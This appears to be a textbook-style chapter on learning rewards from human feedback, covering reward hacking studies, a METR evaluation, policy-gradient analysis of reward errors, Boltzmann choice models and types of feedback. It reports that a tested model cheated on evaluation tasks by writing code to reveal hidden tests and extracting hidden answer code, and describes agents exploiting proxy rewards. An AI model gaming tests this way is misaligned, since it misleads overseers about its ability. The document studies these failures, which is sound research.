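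Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and true rewards are still correlated. Along route A, their correlation is about 0.99, because the reward of 10 for reaching the goal dominates both. A designer who checks that a proxy tracks the true reward, even on the trained agent's own behaviour, can therefore find a high correlation although the agent ruins the rug.

### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as agents get better at optimising a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated environments: traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. For each proxy, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes,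 the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

As the networks grew, the true return fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five it fell suddenly, when agents above a certain size settled on a different kind of policy.

One of the sudden changes occurred in a task where cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The true reward was based on commuting time and the proxy on average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

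In the pandemic task, the agent could tighten, relax or maintain restrictions in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. The proxy reward included public health and the economy, and the true reward also included political cost. Agents with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. They kept both illness and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues reason that the public would resent strict rules when there were few visible signs of infection.

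In the glucose task, the proxy reward was based on a medical measure of risk and the true reward on the cost for a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At \$0.32 per unit of insulin and \$1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

Many people would prefer the larger agents' policies in these last two tasks. Those policies count as failures only because the researchers stipulated that political cost or money belonged in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin task reverses the roles, with health as the true reward and cost as the flaw in the proxy. The experiments therefore show that more capable agents get more of what the proxy rewards by sacrificing what it omits. How much harm this does depends on what the designer left out.

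Pan and colleagues also tested three kinds of capability other than network size. With longer training on the Atari game, the proxy and true returns rose together at first, then the true return fell. More precise control of the cars lowered the true return in the traffic experiment, and more frequent testing for infection lowered it slightly in the pandemic experiment. The proxy return stayed about the same in both of these experiments, so they are weaker evidence that better optimisation caused the drop.

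Greater ability sometimes increased the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting or playing.

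A designer who checked only the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would have missed most of these failures. Over whole runs, the correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, but it was usually still high. It was negative only in the on-ramp task with average speed as the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector they tested told a bad policy from an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

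### A test score that depends on cheating

Scores used to test finished models have the same weakness. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The result is a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

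METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Some of its submissions included code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
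|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Judging from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model's real ability was not far beyond that of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

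METR's figures show that a capable model can pass a test without doing the task as intended, and that the rule for scoring such passes can change the measured time horizon more than twentyfold. They don't show that a flawed training reward taught the model to cheat, because the time horizon is a test score, not the reward used in training.

### Errors that do no harm

A reward function can also be wrong without doing damage, and some errors even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter for policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods change the policy in small steps, making options with a positive advantage more likely. In the simplest case, the program keeps a separate number $\theta_y$ for each option $y$ and picks options with probability proportional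 to $e^{\theta_y}$. Training then changes the number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the option's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage. A mediocre option that the policy already chooses often can therefore gain faster than an excellent one that it hardly ever tries.

Suppose the robot initially takes route A 90% of the time, stays put 9% and takes route B 1%. Its average return under the true reward is 1.84. Now suppose the engineer exaggerates the rug penalty, setting it to 3 per cell instead of 2. Route A then returns 0, and the average return drops to 0.04.

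| Option | Starting probability | Rate of change, true reward | Rate of change, exaggerated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.90 | 0.144 | −0.036 |
| Route B | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Staying put | 0.09 | −0.166 | −0.004 |

With the correct reward, route A's number grows almost seven times as fast as route B's and the probability of route B falls at first, whereas only route B gains with the wrong reward. Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre option can delay training this way for arbitrarily long if the best option is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre option too low a reward removes the delay, so they call the error beneficial.

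They class two kinds of reward error as benign. One is a wrong reward for an option that is still below the policy's average reward at the start, unless that option is really the best one. Training generally moves the policy away from such options anyway. The other is a wrong reward for an option that the policy almost never chooses.

The harmful errors in a proxy reward are those that give a bad option too high a reward. If a bad option gets a higher reward than the best one, training can end in reward hacking. If it gets a middling reward and the policy already chooses it often, training can stall on that option for a long time, even though the best option has the highest reward.

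Whether errors on rare behaviour are benign depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the behaviour has to be, by an exponential factor. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues, who trace reward hacking to behaviour that was rare before training. Under the reward that omits the rug, a robot choosing between the two routes by the formula above will eventually switch to route A, however rarely it takes that route at first. If it starts by taking route A once in a thousand tries instead of once in a hundred, it needs about nine times as much training before it takes that route half the time. An agent may therefore miss a serious error in its reward during a short training run but find it during a longer one.

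The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact knowledge of how each change affects the average reward. To test whether the idea held in real training, Shang and colleagues taught a small language model to meet two conditions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one condition was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked.

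The classification works less well for choosing which reward to use. The researchers trained four language models with 13 learned rewards and tested how well two measures of each reward's quality predicted the models' improvement. The first was the share of comparisons the reward got right, and the second ignored mistakes that the theory classes as unlikely to do harm. The second usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

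The distinction may still help in repairing a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for some behaviour, an error that Shang and colleagues class as harmful. When a written reward ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore prefer to lower the worse one's reward rather than raise the better one's.

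## How feedback is read as a choice

When a robot's owner says that route B was better, a program has to work out what this implies about the reward. On another day she might push the robot off the rug or switch it off. Researchers mostly studied these kinds of feedback separately until Jeon and colleagues proposed a single method for many of them, called reward-rational choice. The method treats whatever the person did as a choice among the things she could have done, and assumes that she tends to choose what scores well under the reward she has in mind.

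### Options and what they stand for

The first part of the method is the choice set $C$, the options that the robot assumes the person chose from. When she compares two routes, the robot knows the set because it showed her both. If she instead demonstrates a route, the set contains every route she could have walked, which the robot has to guess. Jeon and colleagues see a trade-off. The robot can learn from one demonstration that she passed over thousands of routes that nobody could have listed for her, but it may be wrong about what those routes were.

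The second part is the grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs it because a reward function scores trajectories, not sentences or button presses. In a comparison the options are already trajectories, so $\psi(\text{route B})$ is route B. If the owner switches the robot off after its first step, $\psi(\text{off})$ is the trajectory in which the robot takes one step and then stands still until time runs out. Leaving the robot alone translates to the route it was already following, so pressing the button amounts to preferring the stopped trajectory to that route. An instruction may fit many trajectories, in which case $\psi$ gives a probability distribution over them and the method uses their average return.

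### A person who is good enough on average

The third part describes how reliably the person chooses. Write $r(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory $\tau$ under a reward function $r$. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that she chooses option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where $\beta$ is a number that sets how reliably she picks the better option.

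Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They represent such a person as someone whose average return falls short of the best available return by some amount $\varepsilon$. In the room, the best return is 4. Suppose the owner chooses among the three behaviours herself and averages 3.7, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Many patterns of choice give that average:

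| Route B | Route A | Staying put | Average return | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | 0.150 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.925 | 0 | 0.075 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 3.7 | 0.44 |

In the first row she never stays put, and in the second she never takes route A, but neither follows from her average. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick, among the distributions with her average, the one with the highest entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which measures how uncertain the choice is. This avoids adding any assumption about her beyond the average.

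To find it, write $r_c$ for $r(\psi(c))$ and maximise $H$ under two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and the average return $\sum_c p_c r_c$ equals the best return minus $\varepsilon$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the first condition and $\beta$ to the second:

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c \;-\; \lambda\Big(\sum_c p_c - 1\Big) + \beta\Big(\sum_c p_c r_c - \max_c r_c + \varepsilon\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_c$ to zero gives

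$$-\ln p_c - 1 - \lambda + \beta r_c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_c \propto e^{\beta r_c}$$

Dividing by the sum over all options makes the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the Boltzmann formula. The average return rises with $\beta$, so each $\varepsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. In the room, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1, which produces the third row of the table.

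When $\beta$ is 0, every option is equally likely and her choices carry no information about the reward. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, she always picks the best option. Between these extremes, each extra point of return multiplies an option's odds by $e^\beta$, so with $\beta = 1$ an advantage of two points makes route B about 7.4 times as likely as route A. A negative $\beta$ would describe someone who favours the worse options. Only the product of $\beta$ and the return affects the probabilities, so a $\beta$ of 1 describes different behaviour if the rewards are in different units.

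The derivation is a reason to use the formula when all you know about someone is how well she does on average, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Simon's person accepts anything above a threshold, whereas the Boltzmann chooser makes worse mistakes less often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to do this perfectly, she would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, which is odd in a model of people with limited reasoning ability. The model is still standard in RLHF, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and most work treats $\beta$ as fixed.

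### From one answer to a belief

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of a choice if the reward is known. The robot has the opposite problem, and Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the robot's belief in reward function $r$ before the feedback, and $P(r \mid c)$ is its belief afterwards.

Suppose the robot knows that reaching the goal is worth 10 and that each step costs 1. It also knows that the penalty for a rug cell is either 0 or 2, and gives each a probability of one half. The owner then says that she prefers route B to route A. With $\beta = 1$:

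| Rug penalty | Return of A | Return of B | Probability that she prefers B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

If her answers are independent given the reward, a second answer favouring B raises the robot's belief that the penalty is 2 to 0.98. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. If her second answer favours A by mistake, the belief falls back to 0.50, and the robot can recover with more answers.

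The size of the update depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ both probabilities are 0.5 and the robot learns nothing. As $\beta$ goes to infinity they approach 0 and 1, and the feedback becomes a constraint on the reward:

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $c^*$ is the option she chose. In the room, her preference for route B would rule out every rug penalty below 1, the value at which the two routes tie. Constraints are simple to work with, but a single slip can rule out the true reward for good.

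The room example has only two options and two possible rewards. A real task may have too many of each to sum over, so programs approximate the sums or look for the one reward function that makes the feedback most likely. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that practical versions may rely on a finite set of states, on rewards that are weighted sums of features, or on random samples of the options.

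### When the robot assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about what the person could have chosen. In its example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

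The same thing can happen in the room. Suppose a chair blocks route B, and the owner demonstrates route A because her only other option is to stay put. A robot that knows about the chair barely changes its belief in a rug penalty of 2, from 0.50 to 0.47. A robot that thinks she could have taken route B lowers that belief to 0.12. Both robots use the same formula and the same $\beta$.

If the person does something outside the choice set that the robot assumed, the robot can detect the error and switch to a safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that the robot can't detect this way. They simulated a person demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. The robot interpreted each demonstration once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one, and planned a route from each interpretation. The regret is the true return the robot lost by using the wrong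 set.

| The robot's assumed set | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra options | yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra options | no | 0.23 |
| Does both | no | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set usually did not affect the robot's performance. A few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, largely account for the mean in the last row.

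Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to make the robot more confident in the right reward. Exchanging the person's set and the robot's set turns the error in the first row into the error in the second and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same feedback from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. The result therefore does not apply to a robot that always errs in the same direction.

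The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have taken several routes that were shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when she wanted the opposite.

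A small error about which options the person considered can also lead the robot to learn a badly wrong reward. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that was what she understood "goal" to mean. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the reward it learned had a regret of 0.67.

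Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest giving the robot a large choice set. A large set is less likely to leave out the person's real alternatives, and leaving them out causes the worst cases. But it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts or the chair, where the robot's set was already too large. The experiments used simulated people and mostly drew the choice sets at random, so they don't show which errors are common in practice.

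### Options that are nearly the same

Even with a correct choice set, the robot can be misled if some of the options are nearly identical. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two near-copies of the right-hand route are added, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although the left route is as good as before.

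*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a second derivation of the formula that makes the reason clearer. Each option's return gets a random bonus, drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Her choices then follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Three similar routes get three independent bonuses, and so three chances at the highest total. But a whim that makes someone go right today would make all three routes more appealing at once.

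The formula implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on what else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gerard Debreu raised the classic objection to it in 1960, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with red and blue buses. If half of all passengers prefer red buses, a second company running red buses should not raise the red buses' share to two thirds, but under the formula it would.

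For a robot, near-copies change how much it learns. Suppose its program counts several versions of a route that differ by a few centimetres, and the owner chooses one version of route B. With the same starting beliefs and $\beta = 1$ as before:

| Versions of route A | Versions of route B | Belief in a rug penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.77 |

Even when a person's preference stays the same, the robot learns too much from her choice if the choice has few near-copies and too little if it has many. Bobu and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid in robotics, because a robot's possible trajectories form a continuum and some are always more crowded together than others.

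Their remedy, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories in the set:

$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

Here $s$ measures how alike two trajectories are in their features. Three identical versions of a route then share the weight of one, and the belief in the room returns to 0.88 in every row. Similar ideas appeared earlier in economics. In the nested logit model, a person first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) credits this model to Ben-Akiva and McFadden in the 1970s.

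Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on people recruited online. One group saw a left route and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% chose the left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model had predicted 23% and LESS had predicted 47.5%. The 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the second group had only 37 people and the task used a single small grid.

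It is not as clear how much LESS improves learning. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when the simulated people chose according to that model, so the case for LESS depends on how real people choose. In a separate experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. When the arm learned from one person's demonstration to keep away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model across different small samples of possible trajectories. With all 12 demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. Neither result shows which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. LESS also needs a list of features for judging similarity, and a designer may choose the wrong ones.

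Text has the same problem, since any answer has many near-equivalents. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on choices between short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and chose informative answers about 70% of the time. When each question came with one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. When it came with one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%. If the three informative answers split their 70% evenly, each gets about 23%, while the short answer gets 30%. A Boltzmann model therefore gives the short answer the highest reward. The published results cover only one question, about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize.

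Asking only for comparisons between two answers avoids this split, but near-copies can still distort the result when people disagree. If a single Boltzmann chooser made all the comparisons, enough of them would recover her rewards up to a constant. With a mixed population, the usual way of fitting one reward function ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. Adding near-copies of one answer can therefore raise the ranking of another that usually beats it.

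Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies of answers to a dataset can substantially change the rewards fitted to it. They demonstrated this with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies. Giving less weight to answers that resemble others, much as LESS does with trajectories, kept the rewards almost unchanged when near-copies were added. The researchers built the example to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs in real datasets.

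## Judging, showing and correcting behaviour

The robot's owner can respond to its trip across the room by approving of the trip, scoring it, comparing it with another, showing the robot a better route, pushing the robot aside or switching it off. The robot can interpret nearly all of these responses as choices from a set of options, but the options and the effort required of her differ between types of response.

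### Approval and ratings

The easiest response for a person to give is to press one of two buttons, "good" or "bad". If a program treated the presses as rewards of +1 and −1, a robot trained to collect them would gain from a longer trip with more steps to approve of. Jeon and colleagues also point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did compared with what they expected. They therefore take "good" to mean the trajectory the robot took and "bad" to mean the one the person expected, which the robot has to guess.

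How much the robot should learn from the feedback depends heavily on that guess. Suppose, as before, that the robot gives equal chances to a rug penalty of 0 and one of 2, and that $\beta$ is 1. It drives over the rug and the owner presses "good". If she expected it to go round, the robot's belief in a penalty of 2 should fall from 0.50 to 0.12. If she expected it to stay in its corner, she may just be pleased that it moved, and the belief should only fall to 0.47.

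A rating offers more options, such as the numbers from 0 to 10. It doesn't fit the choice model neatly, because if every score stands for the trajectory being rated, the Boltzmann formula makes all the scores equally likely whatever the reward is. A program can instead look for a reward function whose total over the trajectory is close to the score. This assumes people use the scale evenly, but the difference between 3 and 5 may not mean the same to someone as the difference between 5 and 7.

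In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared ratings with approval using 90 crowdworkers, who watched clips of a real robot trying to press a button. Half of them judged each three-second clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. They all saw 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again.

| What counts as the same answer | Average agreement with own earlier answers | Agreement expected from random answers |
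|---|---|---|
| Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores at most 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores at most 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is calculated as if random answers were spread evenly over the options, but people who mostly use the top of the scale would agree with themselves more often by chance. Still, a tolerance of two points doesn't obviously make the test easier for ratings than for buttons, and with that tolerance the two groups were about equally consistent. They also took about the same time, 29 minutes for the buttons and 30 for the ratings.

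Ratings also varied more, both within and between people. Between the two rounds, 27 of the 45 raters changed their pattern of answers significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 people using buttons. On average, a rater's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other raters, compared with 58% for the buttons. A finer scale makes such differences easier to detect, but they still make the scores harder to pool, because one person may give a 7 to behaviour that another would give a 4.

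Yu and colleagues then trained a separate policy on each person's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot, where the best possible return was 14. Policies trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted to make low scores negative, returned about 0.9 less on average than those trained on good-or-bad answers. The researchers also wrote a filter that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and gives more weight to those that clearly belong to one. With the filter, policies trained on scores returned 4.2 more than those trained on good-or-bad answers. It is too early to conclude that ratings are better in general, because the good-or-bad answers were not filtered and came from different people, and there was only one task. But the result suggests that much of the trouble with ratings comes from how programs process them.

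### Comparisons and rankings

In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. She doesn't have to score them, so a strict judge who would give them 3 and 5 and a lenient judge who would give them 7 and 9 make the same choice. She also doesn't need to be able to do the task herself, but she has to watch two behaviours for each answer.

A comparison shows which of two behaviours a person prefers, but not by how much. An owner who slightly prefers that the robot avoid the rug and one who would be furious to find wheel marks on it would both choose route B, which avoids the rug. That single choice fits a rug penalty of 2 almost as well as a penalty of 2,000.

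A program can treat a ranking of several behaviours as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best, then the best of those left, and so on. If the owner ranks route B first, route A second and staying put last, the robot gets the equivalent of three comparisons. The two that include staying put are evidence that the trip is worth making, which the robot could not have learned by comparing only the two routes.

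### Demonstrations

The owner can also steer the robot along route B herself, and the robot treats this as a choice from all the routes she could have taken. If the robot instead watches her walk across the room, it also has to work out which of its own movements correspond to hers.

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, a program learns to predict which action the demonstrator would take in each state, and the robot takes that action. This method uses no reward function, but the robot may do poorly in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. If it has learned only which way to go from each position, and the owner moves the rug onto route B, it will drive over the rug.

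Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstration and then trains a policy on it. A robot that has learned to avoid rug cells can plan a new route when the rug moves. Ng and Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Early methods mostly treated the demonstration as a constraint on the reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this constraint, so a program needs another rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Later methods used the Boltzmann model. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept a probability for each possible reward function, while Ziebart and colleagues (2008) looked for the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

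If the return is a weighted sum $w^\top f(\tau)$ of a trajectory's feature totals, the program can find that reward in small steps. It starts with a guess at the weights, works out which trajectories the person would probably choose under them, and changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau_D)}{\partial w} = \beta\Big( f(\tau_D) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau) \Big)$$

Here $\tau_D$ is the demonstration, and the bracket is the difference between what she did and what the current guess predicts. Suppose the program starts with weights of 10 for the goal, −1 for each step and 0 for each rug cell, and considers only the two routes and staying put. It then predicts that she will take route A 88% of the time, and that she will average 1.76 rug cells and 4.2 steps across the three options. She demonstrated route B, which has no rug cells and six steps. The program therefore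 lowers the weight on rug cells, but it also raises the weight on steps by about the same amount. The demonstration could come from an owner who cares about her rug or from one who doesn't mind a longer trip.

A robot can learn some things from a demonstration that it can't learn from a comparison. Suppose it knows that the rug penalty is 2 but thinks that reaching the goal is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. If the owner says that route B is better than route A, the robot's probability that the goal is worth 10 stays at 0.50, since both routes reach the goal. If she demonstrates route B, that probability rises above 0.99, because she chose to make the trip when she could have stayed put.

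Demonstrations also require more of the person, who has to be able to do the task well and often needs equipment for controlling the robot. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it is hard to outperform the demonstrator with inverse reinforcement learning, even though the method learns an aim and not just movements.

They also note, citing a 2017 paper by Basu and colleagues, that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The owner may walk across the rug in her socks but not want a wheeled robot to cross it. A driver may brake later than she would like as a passenger, because at the wheel she knows what she is about to do. A robot that treats such a demonstration as showing how it should behave will learn the wrong reward, however skilled the person is. Asking the person to judge what the robot did avoids this particular mistake.

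### Pushes, directions and improved versions

If the robot is heading for the rug, the owner can push it aside. Engineers long treated a push as a disturbance or as a change to the current movement only, so the robot would make the same mistake next time. Jeon and colleagues treat the push as a choice among all the pushes she could have given.

To interpret a push, the robot needs to know what it implies for the rest of the route. If the push changes only the robot's position at that moment, the robot will drift back onto the rug. The usual grounding bends the whole route smoothly. Let $\tau_R$ be the planned trajectory, $T$ its last moment and $\Delta q$ the displacement at time $t$. The push then stands for the trajectory that solves

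$$\min_\tau \|\tau - \tau_R\|_A^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau(0)=\tau_R(0),\;\; \tau(T)=\tau_R(T),\;\; \tau(t)=\tau_R(t)+\Delta q$$

The matrix $A$ sets how the program measures the distance between two trajectories, and it can penalise abrupt changes. For example, suppose the robot plans a straight route through five positions, and the owner pushes it one cell to the left at the third. If the program minimises the squared differences between neighbouring displacements, the five positions move left by 0, ½, 1, ½ and 0 cells.

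The start and end of the route stay fixed, so the robot learns nothing from the push about whether the goal is worth reaching. The designer also has to guess how the owner meant the route to bend, and the owner may have wanted a wider detour. The owner has to be within arm's reach and push at the right moment, which is reasonable with a small robot in a living room but not with a car.

A person can also correct an agent by giving a direction, such as "more to the left", without specifying how far. In *CueLearner* (2025), Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these corrections and used it to steer an agent towards useful actions. The corrections helped the agent explore, while a reward for succeeding at the task still defined its goal.

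Most of the labels came from simulated teachers. In a billiards game, the agent needed five times as many good-or-bad labels as directions to learn equally fast, and for a four-legged robot navigating to a goal, it needed almost ten times as many. This makes sense, because the billiards teacher approved only of shots within 5° of the right direction. A random shot has about a 3% chance of that, and the agent can't tell from "bad" which way to adjust its aim. Demonstrations were even more efficient in the navigation task, where 50 to 100 labels were enough, compared with 350 to 500 directions. In billiards, directions did as well as demonstrations or slightly better.

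The researchers also gave 500 directions themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy took a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. Directions worked less well when the environment was very different from the one used in training. In one such simulated building, the robot reached its goal 68% of the time without corrections and 65% with them. The success rate fell to 61% when the researchers removed the limit on how far a correction could turn the robot.

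A person can also replace an agent's behaviour with a better version, by drawing a new route for a robot or rewriting a chatbot's answer. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a comparison between the original and the improved version. Some earlier work treated the improved version more like a demonstration, which can mislead the agent. Someone who corrects a wrong date in an answer may leave a clumsy opening sentence alone. Her version is better than the original, but a program that treats it as a demonstration will infer that she wanted the clumsy sentence. Writing an improved version also takes more effort than choosing between two answers, because the person has to come up with the improvement herself.

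### Marking a part and switching off

Approval of a whole trip doesn't show which part was good. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking the person to mark the stretch of a given length that has the highest reward. The options are all the stretches of that length, and each option is interpreted as the stretch itself.

On route A, the four steps have rewards of −1, −3, −3 and 9. If the robot asks the owner for the best two consecutive steps, she will almost certainly mark the last two, because the last one reaches the goal. She would do this whether or not she cared about the rug, so the robot learns almost nothing about it. If the robot asks for the worst two steps, she will probably mark the two on the rug, which raises the probability it assigns to a rug penalty of 2 from 0.50 to 0.64.

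She might also mark the first step, because that step committed the robot to crossing the rug. It carries a penalty of only 1, but its advantage is negative. Interpreting her answer correctly requires knowing whether she is judging what happened during a step or the decision to take it.

In the choice model, an owner who switches the robot off prefers the stopped trajectory to the planned one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first modelled such a choice in 2017 as a game in which the robot has only one possible action.

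Suppose the owner presses the button after the first step of route A. The stopped trajectory returns −1. Carrying on would return 2 if the rug penalty is 2, and 6 if it is 0, so pressing the button is a mistake in either case. The mistake is smaller if the penalty is 2, so the probability the robot assigns to that penalty rises to 0.98. If the robot assumes instead that she never makes mistakes, it must conclude that crossing the rug returns −1 or less, which means a penalty of at least 3.5 per cell.

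Both readings are probably wrong. She may well have stopped the robot so that she could send it round the rug, which she would prefer to leaving it where it is. The grounding leaves out what she intends to do next, so a robot that takes it literally will overestimate how much she dislikes what it was doing.

Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but the owner has to keep watching to press it in time. If she doesn't press it, the robot's belief in a penalty of 2 falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, even assuming she was in the room.

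### Nine dimensions

Researchers have sorted feedback in many ways, often simply into explicit and implicit. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers and proposed nine dimensions:

- Intent: whether the person wants to evaluate behaviour, instruct the agent or describe something, or has no intention of giving feedback.
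- Expression: explicit, such as a button press, or implicit, such as a gesture that a program has to interpret.
- Engagement: whether she gives feedback unprompted or in answer to a request.
- Relation: whether she judges one behaviour by itself or relative to another.
- Content: whether the feedback concerns particular behaviour, a general feature of behaviour or the circumstances of the feedback, such as her poor eyesight.
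- Actuality: whether she has observed the behaviour or is imagining it.
- Time span: a single step, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour as a whole.
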